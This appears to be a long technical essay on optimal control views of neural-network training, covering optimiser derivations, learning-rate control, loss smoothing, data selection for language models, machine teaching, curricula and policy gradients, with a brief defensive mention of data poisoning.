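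The condition at infinite time is essential to the rule. If $\gamma = 0$ and the weight starts at a distance of 1 from the minimum, the optimal initial velocity is −1. If we instead start the Euler-Lagrange equation at −0.99 and run it forward, the growing term has a coefficient of only 0.005, yet after ten time units the weight is about 110 from the minimum. In practical momentum, friction removes such an error. Using the optimal equation requires already knowing which initial velocity leads to the minimum. For a quadratic loss, we can find this velocity with algebra, but in general finding it requires knowledge of the loss far from the current weights.

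With many weights, the same calculation applies separately to each direction of curvature. Gradient descent converges four times as fast in a direction with four times the curvature, but the optimal policy without discounting converges only twice as fast, because its decay rate is proportional to the square root of the curvature. For a short time $\Delta t$, the undiscounted update is $-\sqrt{\eta k}\,H^{-1/2}\nabla\ell\,\Delta t$, which Vastola and colleagues call the ballistic rule. It is a compromise between gradient descent and Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by $H^{-1}$.

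They tried the ballistic rule on two image-classification tasks, training a network with two hidden layers on MNIST digits and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The rule generally did better than stochastic gradient descent and as well as or worse than Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each weight. But $H$ requires too much computation, so they replaced it with a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divided the gradient by the square root of that average. This is essentially RMSprop, an optimiser from 2012. The experiment shows that a familiar rule resembles the ballistic one and works on small problems. It gives little evidence about the value of planning ahead, since training never involved a plan.

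### Leaving a local minimum

A long horizon makes the most difference when the loss has more than one minimum. Vastola and colleagues used a loss with two wells,

$$\ell(\theta_1,\theta_2) = (\theta_1^2 - 1)^2 + \theta_2^2 - \tfrac12\theta_1,$$

with $\eta = k = 1$ and a discount rate of 0.1. The shallow well has its bottom near $\theta_1 = -0.93$, where the loss is 0.48, and the deep one near $\theta_1 = 1.06$, where it is −0.51. Between them the loss rises to 1.03. Gradient descent from the shallow side ends in the shallow well. The optimal path climbs over the barrier, with the loss rising on the way, and settles in the deep well.

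Crossing to the deep well is optimal here because it adds less to the total cost than staying in the shallow one. Compared with a learner that is in the deep well from the start, staying in the shallow well adds about 1 per unit of time, or 10 in total at this discount rate, while crossing adds at most 2.7 in total. At discount rates above about 0.54, the optimal plan from the bottom of the shallow well is never to leave it, because the lower loss comes too late to make up for the cost of crossing.

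Vastola and colleagues found the path by dividing it into a series of points, fixing the first and the last, and minimising the total cost over the points in between. Because they fixed the last point near the deep minimum, the calculation shows what a good route looks like when the destination is known in advance. They did the minimisation by gradient descent on the whole path.

This behaviour also occurs more generally. Huang, Kalise and Kouhkouh (2025), in *Non-Convex Global Optimization as an Optimal Stabilization Problem*, study the same objective with $\eta = k = 1$. They prove that, for a small enough discount rate, an optimal path eventually comes as close as we like to the set of global minimisers and stays there. They assume that the loss is continuous and bounded, attains its minimum, and exceeds that minimum by at least a fixed amount at any fixed distance from the minimisers.

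Travelling to a global minimiser and staying there adds only a finite amount to the total cost, however small the discount rate $\gamma$ is, while spending a fixed share of the discounted time elsewhere adds an amount that grows like $1/\gamma$. In the double well, where the journey adds at most 2.7, an optimal plan with $\gamma = 0.01$ can spend at most about 5% of its discounted time where the loss is more than 0.5 above the minimum.

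Huang and colleagues describe their approach as embedding a finite-dimensional problem in an infinite-dimensional one. This is reasonable for a theorem about dynamics but circular as a way to train a network. Computing the optimal path requires the value function over the whole weight space, and anyone who could compute that could also find the loss's global minimum.

### Minibatch noise

So far the learner has followed exact gradients. A minibatch gradient equals the full gradient plus an error that averages to zero. Li, Tai and E (2015), in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms*, describe the resulting motion of the weights by a stochastic differential equation:

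$$d\theta_t = -\nabla\ell(\theta_t)\,dt + \sqrt{\eta\,\Sigma(\theta_t)}\,dW_t.$$

The first term is the downhill drift. In the second, $W_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradient error. One training step covers $\eta$ units of time, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A larger $\eta$ also makes the noise stronger.

The equation approximates the distribution of many training runs. It cannot reproduce an individual run, because its random numbers are different from the minibatches that run drew. Li, Tai and E prove that, over a fixed time, the equation's error in the expected value of any well-behaved function of the weights is at most a constant times $\eta$. Gradient descent without noise satisfies a bound of the same order, although the noisy equation had a smaller error in their simulations. A corrected drift, $-\nabla(\ell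 + \tfrac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla\ell\|^2)$, reduces the error to order $\eta^2$. A sequel, *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018), generalizes the approximation theorems.

The learning rate can now be the control. Let the algorithm use a fraction $u$ of the maximum rate $\eta$, with $u$ between 0 and 1, and let the cost be the expected loss at the end of the run. For a single weight with $\ell = \tfrac12 a\theta^2$ and constant noise variance $\Sigma$, one update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta u(a\theta + \xi)$, where $\xi$ is the gradient error. Squaring this, averaging over the error and keeping the leading terms gives an equation for the expected loss $m$:

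$$\dot m = -2a\,u\,m + \tfrac12 a\,\eta\Sigma\,u^2.$$

The descent term is proportional to $u$ and the noise term to $u^2$, so when $m$ is small a high learning rate does more harm than good. A lower expected loss now can never lead to a higher one later. The best policy is therefore to make $m$ fall as fast as possible at every moment. Minimising the right-hand side over $u$ gives

$$u = \min\left(1, \frac{2m}{\eta\Sigma}\right).$$

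The algorithm should run at full rate until the expected loss falls to $\eta\Sigma/2$, then reduce the rate in proportion to the loss. (If the curvature $a$ is negative, the full rate is always best, because noise lowers the average of a function that curves downwards.)

Suppose $a = 1$ and $\eta\Sigma = 0.1$. At a constant full rate, the loss stalls at $m = 0.025$, where descent and noise balance. The controlled rate switches at $m = 0.05$. From then on $\dot m = -20m^2$, so $m = 0.05/(1+t)$, where $t$ is the time since the switch.

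| Time since switch | Fraction of full rate | Expected loss, controlled rate | Expected loss, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

The rule is a feedback policy, but in this model the expected loss evolves deterministically, so we can also write the rule as a fixed schedule. After the switch, the rate falls as $1/(1+at)$, which agrees in the long run with schedules already proposed in optimisation theory.

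### From one weight to a network

A real network has many weights and an unknown, changing curvature. Li, Tai and E treat the loss as locally quadratic in each weight separately, estimate curvature and noise from running averages of recent weights and gradients, and give each weight its own learning rate. They adjust the momentum coefficient $\mu$ in a similar way. More momentum speeds up early descent, up to a point, but the loss then stalls at a higher level, $\eta\Sigma/(4(1-\mu))$. In the example above, $\mu = 0.8$ would raise this level from 0.025 to 0.125. Their approximate policy therefore uses high momentum far from the minimum and lowers it once noise dominates.

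They tested the two controlled algorithms on three small networks. The table gives each method's best average test accuracy across the settings searched.

| Method | MNIST, one hidden layer | CIFAR-10, fully connected | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled learning rate | 92.5% | 46.1% | 87.5% |
| Adagrad | 92.3% | 45.7% | 87.8% |
| Adam | 92.4% | 46.0% | 88.1% |
| Controlled momentum | 92.4% | 46.1% | 87.6% |
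| Fixed momentum | 91.4% | 45.3% | 86.8% |
| Momentum on a preset schedule | 90.8% | 44.6% | 86.9% |

Networks trained with the controlled learning rate were no more accurate than those trained with well-tuned Adagrad or Adam, but the controlled version was easier to tune. It worked with a wide range of settings, and a maximum rate of 1 was usable in all three cases, while the best settings for Adagrad and Adam differed between networks. Each pass over the data was 40 to 60% slower than with plain stochastic gradient descent. The comparison for the convolutional network used five learning rates per method, with one run each.

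The control problem stays simple when every weight has its own rate. When several directions must share one rate, the rate that is best at each moment may be bad for the run as a whole. An example is a run of 20 time units with two directions, of curvature 10 and 0.1, that both have $\eta\Sigma = 0.1$ and start at an expected loss of 1.

| Shared learning rate | Expected total loss at the end |
|---|---|
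| Chosen at each moment to make the total fall fastest | about 0.39 |
| Full rate throughout | 0.068 |
| Full rate, then a straight line to zero over the last time unit | 0.051 |

The moment-by-moment policy lowers the learning rate early to reduce noise in the steep direction, which almost stops progress in the flat direction. But noise in the steep direction is harmless until late in the run, because even a short period of descent removes it. An error in that direction is multiplied by $e^{-20}$ for every unit of time at the full rate, so the corresponding costate, the sensitivity of the final loss to that error, is negligible until just before the end.

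Developers of language models typically raise the learning rate over a short warm-up, keep it constant or lower it slowly for most of the run, and bring it close to zero at the end. The two-direction model explains the high rate in the middle and the fall at the end. It also explains why these schedules depend on the planned length of the run, unlike the one-weight rule, which depends only on the current loss. It does not explain the warm-up, because the stochastic differential equation assumes steps small enough to be stable from the beginning. With only two fixed curvatures, the model also cannot give the numerical values of the schedule for a particular language model.

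### Smoothing the loss

Noise can also carry weights out of a local minimum, but the expected waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. Chaudhari, Oberman and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Relaxation*, instead change the landscape on which the weights descend. In control terms, imagine a controller that starts at weights $\theta$ and steers for a time $\tau$ while noise of variance $1/\beta$ per unit time disturbs it. It pays half its squared speed along the way and the loss at its final position. The lowest expected cost, $u(\theta,\tau)$, is a smoothed version of the loss:

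$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial \tau} = -\frac12\|\nabla u\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\beta}\nabla^2u, \qquad u(\theta,0) = \ell(\theta).$$

This is a Hamilton-Jacobi equation with an added diffusion term, and machine learning researchers were already using its solution under the name local entropy. This solution favours wide minima over narrow ones. For example, with $\beta = \tau = 1$, a one-dimensional quadratic well with curvature $h$ and zero loss at the bottom has a smoothed loss of $\tfrac12\ln(1+h)$ there. This is 0.35 for a curvature of 1 and 2.31 for a curvature of 100, so the narrow well would have to be about 2 units deeper to have the same smoothed loss at its bottom as the wide one.

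Nobody can solve the equation for millions of weights. Chaudhari and colleagues instead estimate the gradient of $u$, which is an average of the loss gradients at nearby weights. An inner run of noisy gradient steps, kept near the current weights, samples these gradients, and the outer step uses their average. If $\tau$ is small, the inner run settles exponentially fast, but above a threshold it can be slow. Training starts with a larger $\tau$, which smooths the loss strongly, and gradually reduces it to restore the original loss by the end.

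For slightly modified dynamics, this procedure provably reaches a lower expected loss than stochastic gradient descent. Such proofs are rare for non-convex losses. However, this one is in continuous time and does not account for the extra gradient evaluations in the inner run. *Deep Relaxation of Controlled Stochastic Gradient Descent via Singular Perturbations* (2022) later adds a control variable to the algorithm itself.

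### A distribution over weights

Jabir, Šiška and Szpruch (2019), in *Mean-Field Neural ODEs via Relaxed Optimal Control*, derive noisy gradient descent in another way. They return to control over layers, but each layer now chooses a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set. Control theorists call this a relaxed control. The cost includes $\sigma^2/2$ times the relative entropy, which measures how far the distribution departs from a prior chosen in advance. In the sign convention used here for the Hamiltonian $H$, the optimal distribution satisfies

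$$\nu_t(a) \propto \text{prior}(a)\,\exp\left(\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,H(x_t,p_t,a)\right),$$

where the expectation is over the data. Weights that raise the average Hamiltonian become more likely, and the preference is sharper when $\sigma$ is small. The activations and costates on the right depend in turn on the distributions in all layers, so the formula is a condition to satisfy and not an explicit solution.

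Noisy gradient descent, with noise of strength $\sigma$ and a pull towards the prior, moves the distribution towards satisfying this condition. Jabir and colleagues prove that the regularised objective never increases during this process. The plain loss may increase because the noise introduces a bias. If $\sigma$ is large enough, the optimal distribution is unique and the algorithm approaches it exponentially fast, at a rate that does not depend on the number of weights.

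Requiring large $\sigma$ is a severe restriction, because the strong regularisation that guarantees convergence also keeps the weights close to the prior. Suppose the average Hamiltonian is the weight $a$ and the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The optimal mean is then $2/\sigma^2$, which is 1 for $\sigma^2 = 2$ but only 0.1 for $\sigma^2 = 20$. The theorem also establishes optimality only for the distribution that noisy gradient descent eventually reaches, not for the path it takes to get there.

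### Optimal for which objective?

All these derivations start from a chosen objective. Vastola and colleagues penalize the loss at every moment of training, and point out that penalizing it only at the end would lead to different rules. If only the final loss counted, with a fixed end time, no discounting and no noise, the optimal path would be a straight line at constant speed, whatever the loss along the way. Most developers care about the final loss, so the objective that produces gradient descent is not obviously theirs.

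The general form of the objective replaces the penalty on $\dot\theta$ with a penalty on $\dot\theta - f(\theta)$, where the drift $f$ describes how the weights would move without control. Vastola and colleagues show that a rotational drift makes spiralling paths optimal, and a drift towards zero makes the optimal path end away from the minimum of the loss.

With a suitable drift, even a rule that increases the loss can be optimal. For example, if $\ell = \theta^2/2$, $\eta = k = 1$, $\gamma = 10$ and $f = 1.127\,\theta$, the optimal policy is $\dot\theta = \theta$, which moves the weight away from the minimum forever. This happens because the immediate penalty for resisting the drift outweighs the heavily discounted reduction in later loss. If we can choose the drift, discount rate and distance measure freely, we learn almost nothing about a rule by showing that it is optimal for some objective.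 The earlier theorem that a wide class of learning rules amounts to natural gradient descent has the same weakness.

Vastola and colleagues use this freedom more modestly. They suggest that updates that do not point downhill may be optimal responses to background dynamics, such as the decay of connections between neurons. Such decay can explain the updates if someone measures it independently. Inferring the background dynamics from the learning rule and then using them to explain the rule would be circular.

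The learning-rate rule of Li, Tai and E is better justified. It minimises the expected loss at the end of training, which is the objective a developer would choose anyway, and the noise and curvature it uses can be estimated from the run. But it optimises only the length of each step and takes the direction as given, so it does not explain why one should use gradients in the first place.

### Planning under beliefs

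Planning many steps ahead requires knowledge about the loss that a learner lacks. Vastola and colleagues propose that the learner plan with its beliefs about the loss, take a short step, update those beliefs from the new gradient, and plan again. In their main example, the learner approximates the loss as a quadratic around the current weights, with an estimated gradient $m_t$ and a curvature proportional to an estimated gradient variance $V_t$. Unless new gradients arrive, the learner expects both estimates to drift towards zero and become more uncertain.

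The use of gradient variance as a stand-in for curvature comes from a simple model. If noise jostles the weights around a minimum, the gradient varies more where the loss curves more steeply, and for a quadratic loss the variance is proportional to the curvature. Assuming also that the weights move in the ballistic regime and that beliefs change slowly, they obtain

$$\Delta\theta = -\sqrt{\eta k}\;V_t^{-1/2}\,m_t\,\Delta t.$$

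This has the form of Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. The square root, which some researchers have regarded as a flaw to fix, follows here from planning without discounting. Unlike the fully informed learner, which did not need to remember past gradients, this learner uses their running average as evidence about the current gradient.

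The derivation is not strictly rigorous. It treats a gradient and its squared deviation from the mean as independent observations, although the second is computed from the first. It also chooses the paths of the beliefs and the weights jointly to minimise a single cost that includes the expected loss. Taken literally, this would favour beliefs that make the plan look good. The term that causes this is zero at the current weights, so replanning after every short step keeps it small.

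With only local beliefs, the learner also loses the main attraction of a long horizon, which was the ability to leave a shallow well for a deeper one. At the bottom of the shallow well in the earlier example, the gradient is zero and the curvature is positive, so a quadratic belief formed there has its only minimum at the current weights. The optimal plan is to stay, however long the horizon. To cross the barrier, the learner would have to believe that a deeper well exists elsewhere, and it cannot get that belief from gradients inside the shallow well. Vastola and colleagues derive the path to the global minimum by assuming a known loss and the Adam-like rule by assuming a local estimate of it, so neither result carries over to the other's setting. They also acknowledge that their definition of optimality ignores memory and computation, which are often the reason for choosing one optimiser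 over another.

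## What happens when the training data is the control?

The derivations of gradient descent start from a given training loss and show how a learner should update its weights. A trainer can also choose which examples each update uses, which changes the loss itself. The weights are still the state and training steps are still time, but the data is now the control. Optimal control theory then gives each example a score for how much its gradient helps to lower some chosen loss later in training, so the choice of that loss determines which examples the model learns from. In one set of experiments, filtering web text with such scores roughly halved the computation that a small language model needed to reach a given accuracy.

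### Scoring an example

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, apply this idea to pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a large corpus. Example $n$ has a loss $l_n(\theta)$ and an example weight $\gamma_n$. The example weights are never negative, add up to 1 and stay fixed throughout training. A second loss $J$, the downstream loss, measures how well the model does on a small set of text that represents what it should be good at. The problem is to choose the example weights that minimise the sum of the downstream loss over the run:

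$$\min_{\gamma}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} J(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t), \qquad L(\theta) = \sum_n \gamma_n\, l_n(\theta).$$

The costate runs backwards through the training steps, as it ran backwards through the layers in backpropagation:

$$p_T = -\nabla J(\theta_T), \qquad p_t = p_{t+1} - \eta\,\nabla^2 L(\theta_t)\,p_{t+1} - \nabla J(\theta_t).$$

The term with second derivatives is there because later updates partly undo, or amplify, a shift in the weights. Gu and colleagues define the costate without the minus sign, so theirs ends at $+\nabla J(\theta_T)$ and is the negative of $p_t$ at every step. In the sign convention used here, the score of example $n$ is

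$$s_n = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} p_{t+1}^\top \nabla l_n(\theta_t).$$

An example's score is positive if, over the whole run, updates on it move the weights in directions that lower the downstream loss from then on.

One training step can be worked by hand for a model with a single weight $\theta$, starting at 0, and two equally weighted examples with losses $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$. The downstream loss equals the first example's loss. The two gradients at 0 are −1 and 1, so they cancel and $\theta$ stays at 0. The slope of the downstream loss there is −1, which makes the costate 1 (or −1 in the convention of Gu and colleagues). The scores are therefore 1 for the first example and −1 for the second. As a check, with a learning rate of 0.1, changing the example weights to 0.6 and 0.4 moves $\theta$ to 0.02 and lowers the downstream loss from 0.5 to 0.4802, close to the fall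 of 0.02 predicted from the scores.

Over several steps, the result depends on whether the cost counts the downstream loss throughout the run or only at the end. With three steps, a learning rate of 0.5 and everything else as before, the costates are:

| Update | Costate, loss summed over the run | Costate, final loss only |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1 | 1 |

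The summed cost gives most credit to examples that help early, because an early improvement lowers the loss at every later step, while the final cost gives most credit to examples that help late. Gu and colleagues choose the sum because a smaller sum means faster learning, and they argue that minimising it also improves the constants in scaling laws, the formulas that predict loss from model size and training data. A developer who cares only about the finished model might prefer the final cost.

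### Why the condition favours a single example

According to the maximum principle, the optimal example weights maximise $\sum_n \gamma_n s_n$. This expression is linear in the weights, so unless there is a tie, the maximum puts all the weight on the example with the highest score. This is correct in the calculation above, because the first example's loss is the downstream loss. But training a language model on a single document would work poorly, and following the rule literally fails even in small problems.

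Suppose the downstream loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-0.5)^2$ and training takes one step with a learning rate of 1, which gives $\theta=\gamma_1-\gamma_2$. The best example weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, which bring the loss to zero. Starting from equal example weights, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so the literal rule puts all the weight on the first example. This makes $\theta$ overshoot to 1, the scores change sign, and the rule moves all the weight to the second example. It then alternates between the two examples forever, with losses of 0.125 and 1.125. The method of successive approximations oscillated in the same way when updating the weights of a network's layers.

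At the best example weights, both scores are zero. Every choice of $\gamma$ then satisfies the condition, as with the zero costates of a perfectly fitted network, so the condition does not single out 0.75 and 0.25. Gu and colleagues note that several examples can tie for the highest score at the optimum, and that their condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it does not imply that training on one example is best.

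Because the literal update is unstable, their algorithm adds a multiple of each example's score to its weight, then moves the result to the nearest permitted set of weights. They show that this is ordinary gradient descent on the example weights, restricted to the permitted set. The scores also follow from applying the chain rule to the whole training run. The training dynamics matter, since each score depends on all the later updates, but the maximum principle adds little here to what calculus would give.

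### Selecting text for a language model

An exact solution would require training the large model in full, keeping its weights from every step for the backward pass, and repeating this for each revision of the example weights. Gu and colleagues use much less compute by working with a small proxy model of 160 million parameters. They first train the proxy normally for 50,000 steps and save it every 10,000 steps. Using a random sample of 160,000 pieces of text, they then run 100 training steps forwards from each of the five saved versions, compute the costate backwards through those steps, and average the resulting scores. The downstream loss is the proxy's loss on LIMA, a collection of 1,030 varied instructions with high-quality responses.

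These scores cover only the sample. A second small model, with 125 million parameters, learns to predict them from the text and then scores the full corpus of 125 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The last stage adds a random number to each predicted score and keeps the top 40%, about 50 billion tokens. The noise makes the selection more varied. Accuracy was lower without it, but too much noise brought the method close to random selection.

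The procedure revises the example weights only once, starting from equal weights. Each score therefore estimates the effect of giving one example slightly more weight while the rest of the corpus stays the same, but the selection discards 60% of the text at once. For example, ten copies of a useful page all score highly, even though the tenth adds little once the model has learned from the other nine. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose a penalty on similarity between selected examples, but find the full version computationally intractable.

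### Measured gains and extrapolated ones

Gu and colleagues trained models with 160 million to 1.7 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens each. They compared their method with a random sample of the same corpus and with three other filters. RHO-Loss gives priority to text that a reference model trained on LIMA predicts much better than an ordinary model does. DSIR gives priority to text that shares short word sequences with LIMA. IF-Score uses gradients from a single stage of training. The table shows average accuracy on nine standard language tasks.

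| Selection method | 160M | 470M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 43.2% | 47.0% | 49.3% |
| RHO-Loss | 43.1% | 47.0% | 48.9% |
| DSIR | 43.8% | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| IF-Score | 43.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| Control-based selection | 45.0% | 48.2% | 51.0% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the accuracy of conventional training with about half the computation. This twofold speed-up does not count the computation used to select the data, which is about a ninth of what it takes to train that model once. If a developer trained only one model, the speed-up would be closer to 1.6-fold, but the same selected data can be used to train any number of models.

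In an ablation at 160 million parameters, shortening the horizon from 100 steps to one lowered average accuracy only from 45.0% to 44.6%, compared with 43.2% for random data. Most of the gain therefore came from matching gradients over a single step. Looking further ahead, which is the specifically control-theoretic part of the method, added 0.4 points. The stage of training mattered more, as scores from the second half of a longer proxy run gave only 43.4%.

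Gu and colleagues did not compare their method with a classifier trained to recognise good text, a simple and widely used alternative. They present the method as a principled alternative to the complex pipeline behind DCLM, a curated corpus on which they measure test loss, but they did not train a comparison model on DCLM. The results show that control-based selection beats random web text and three other filters at these sizes, but not whether it beats a good text-quality classifier.

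The reported 1.8-fold cut in data demand is partly an extrapolation. In this experiment the corpus had only 50 billion tokens before selection, so the models trained on the selected part several times. Four passes over the best quarter gave the lowest measured test loss. Gu and colleagues then used a fitted scaling law to estimate that conventional training would need another 42 billion tokens to match it.

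The claim about models with some 400 billion parameters is an extrapolation. Gu and colleagues fitted a scaling law to 80 loss readings from the four models they had trained, then applied it to a model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 200 times the parameters and 300 times the tokens of their largest run. The formula predicts a test loss of 2.851 for conventional training and 2.838 for selected data. With the same fitted constants, the gap is about 0.06 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so the predicted advantage shrinks by roughly three quarters. Both fitted curves also level off at the same loss, 2.829, so the formula implies that the benefit of selection eventually vanishes.

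Developers also have to choose a data mixture, the shares of training text that come from web pages, code, books and other sources. The same equations describe this choice if all examples from one source must share a weight. The derivative of the cost with respect to a source's share is then proportional to the average score of its examples, and at the best mixture every source in use has the same average score. Choosing a mixture involves far fewer controls than choosing individual documents. The experiments above did not test how well it works, because Gu and colleagues deliberately used a single source to exclude the effect of mixture weights.

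### Choosing each example in turn

Fixed example weights ignore the order of the data, which can matter a lot. With the two examples from the first calculation, a learning rate of 0.5, and one update on each example, a model's weight that starts at 0 ends at −0.25 if the first example comes first and at 0.25 if the second does. When the trainer can choose a different example at every step, the data becomes a control that varies over time.

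Machine teaching is the extreme case, in which a teacher who knows the learner's algorithm and the desired final weights looks for the shortest sequence of training examples that produces them. Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, solve this problem for a linear model that learns by gradient descent on squared error. The teacher may invent any input and target output up to a fixed size. A greedy teacher, which chooses the example that brings the weights closest to the desired weights at each step, can take many more steps than necessary. In one task it needed 219 steps, while the optimal sequence took 151. Placing the starting and desired weights eight times as far from the origin as in the smallest task raised the optimal number of steps from 148 to 346 and the greedy number from 233 to 10,581.

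The greedy teacher does badly because the learner's weights can shrink quickly but grow only slowly. With inputs and targets of size at most 1, the squared length of the weight vector can increase by only about half the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.01, going from length 0.5 to length 1 takes about 150 steps. From length 1, a well-chosen example can shorten the vector eight times as fast. The greedy teacher takes a direct route that leaves the weights too short, then spends most of its time lengthening them. The optimal path avoids this by taking a less direct route.

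The maximum principle also lets the teacher search in two dimensions, because some optimal path lies in a plane however many weights the linear model has. But its conditions are again only necessary. Lessard and colleagues found two paths between the same start and target that satisfy them but take different amounts of time. The solution is also an open-loop sequence, so small numerical errors accumulate and the learner drifts off the planned path. Lessard and colleagues suggest correcting the sequence as the weights deviate from that path, which would turn the plan into feedback control.

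Language model developers do not know the target weights and cannot invent every example. The teaching results are therefore less useful to them as a method than as a warning about greedy choices, which also failed for a shared learning rate.

### Curricula and replay

Some simple neural networks can be analyzed exactly when the training data changes over time, even without a known set of target weights. In these models a student network learns from labels produced by a fixed teacher network, and every update uses a new example. When the inputs have very many dimensions, the random effects of individual examples average out. A few summary quantities, such as the overlap between the student's weights and the teacher's, then follow deterministic equations. Using these quantities as the state, instead of millions of weights, makes the maximum principle practical to solve.

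Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, use a teacher-student model to study curricula, which present examples in order of difficulty. Some of the inputs determine the label and the rest are irrelevant. The irrelevant inputs are zero in easy examples and large and random in hard ones. The student needs to align its relevant weights with the teacher's and shrink its irrelevant ones. Without regularisation, easy examples cannot shrink the irrelevant weights because the inputs to those weights are zero. A student that ends on hard examples therefore suppresses its irrelevant weights better, while one that ends on easy examples aligns better.

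With a constant learning rate and equal numbers of easy and hard examples, training on easy, then hard, then easy examples again gave a lower error than easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy. With strong weight decay, which shrinks the irrelevant weights by itself, the best order was hard-to-easy. When Mignacco and Mori optimised the learning rate together with the order, easy-to-hard was best in every setting they considered, and the error fell substantially. The best curriculum therefore depends on the learning rate and weight decay as well as the data, which may help explain why earlier experiments with curricula in machine learning gave inconsistent results.

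The three-phase order also did better than both simple orders for a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with added clutter. But the shape of a good schedule may not carry over from one problem to the next, as an experiment on removing noise from images showed. The control was the amount of noise in the training data. In the synthetic model, the best noise level typically fell and then rose, but for handwritten zeros and ones it rose and then fell. On those digits, the optimal schedule reduced the error by up to 40% compared with training at the test noise level throughout. Matching the training data to the test conditions at every step can therefore be a poor choice, even when those conditions are known exactly.

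Order also matters when a trained model must learn something new. Training only on the new task can destroy performance on the old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and the usual remedy is to replay old examples. *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory* (Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco, 2024) treats the choice of task for each example as the control. The optimal plan trained on the new task alone until the losses on the two tasks were about equal, then began replaying the old one. Random interleaving with the same overall share of old examples did worse. Randomising only the replay phase made little difference, so the important part was training on the new task alone at the start.

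This suggests a practical feedback rule of training on the new task until its loss matches the loss on the old one, then alternating between the two. Mori and colleagues tested the rule on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and on CIFAR-10. With little data for the new task, it behaved like training without replay, which was best in that case. With more data, it behaved like interleaving. The rule had the best overall performance across the range of data sizes, and it requires only an estimate of the two losses.

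The gain nearly disappeared when the student learned both tasks from scratch, with the optimal order only marginally better than random interleaving. Pre-training a language model on a mixture of sources is more like this case than like adding a new task to a trained model. If the result carried over to language models, the order of sources would matter more in later stages of training than at the start, but these two-task models are too simple to establish that.

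### What the downstream loss decides

The equations score data only by its effect on the chosen downstream loss. In the two-example calculation, using the second example's loss as the downstream loss reverses both scores, so the trainer would keep only the data it previously discarded. An example scores zero if it affects only weights that the downstream loss does not depend on, even if it is useful for something else.

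Gu and colleagues measured how much this choice matters in practice by repeating the selection for their 160-million-parameter model with other downstream texts.

| Text used for the downstream loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| LIMA, instructions and responses | 45.0% |
| OpenWebText, a collection of web pages | 44.1% |
| LAMBADA, mostly passages from stories | 43.7% |
| No selection | 43.2% |
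| Common Crawl | 43.0% |

With Common Crawl as the target, the procedure was no better than random selection. LIMA was the smallest of the four sets and gave the best result, which Gu and colleagues attribute to its quality and variety. The evaluation tasks did not include LIMA, so the improvement was more than a better fit to the target text. Even so, about a thousand instruction-response pairs determined which 50 billion of 125 billion tokens the models learned from. If those pairs leave out a language or a subject, text in that language or on that subject is selected only if it helps with something they do include. An average over nine English-language tasks could easily hide the resulting gap in what the models learned.

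A teacher and an attacker also differ only in the cost they choose. In *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Zhu (2018) describes data poisoning, in which someone alters training data to produce a harmful model, as the same control problem. The final cost is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants, and the running cost penalises changes to the data that would be easy to detect. As a general defence, Zhu suggests limiting how much control an attacker can have over the learner. When data is selected by downstream loss, the small target set is an obvious thing to protect, since someone who could alter its thousand examples could change which data a model trains on without altering the corpus.

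## In what sense does gradient descent select a policy?

In this version of the framing, the network is the policy, its inputs are situations and its outputs are actions. Gradient descent selects a policy in the sense that it produces a set of weights, which determine the network's output for every input it could receive. It adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the training data, so it never chooses the output for one input in isolation. It also never compares finished policies with each other, which is what "selecting" usually means.

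### Supervised learning as one-step control

In a general control problem, an action has an immediate cost and also affects which situation comes next. Let $c(x,a)$ be the expected loss of action $a$ in situation $x$, averaged over the targets that can occur with $x$. With $k$ inputs still to come, the lowest expected total cost satisfies

$$V_k(x) = \min_a \Big\{ c(x,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{k-1}(x') \mid x, a\big] \Big\}.$$

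In supervised learning, each input is an independent draw from the data distribution, so the next situation $x'$ does not depend on the network's output. The second term is then the same for every action and does not affect which action is best. The best policy therefore takes the action with the lowest immediate expected loss in each situation, and planning ahead cannot improve on it.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit. Supervised learning is an easier case because the learner can use the target to compute the loss for every possible action, whereas a bandit learner observes only the result of the action it took. Training a language model on existing text also fits the one-step description, since the text before each prediction comes from the document rather than the model. The description no longer applies when a model's outputs affect its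 later inputs.

### The policy-gradient formula

Suppose the network assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ to each action, and that action $a$ in situation $x$ earns a reward $r(x,a)$, which is a cost with the sign reversed. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\, r(x,a).$$

Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the weights, and $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, so

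$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) \,\big].$$

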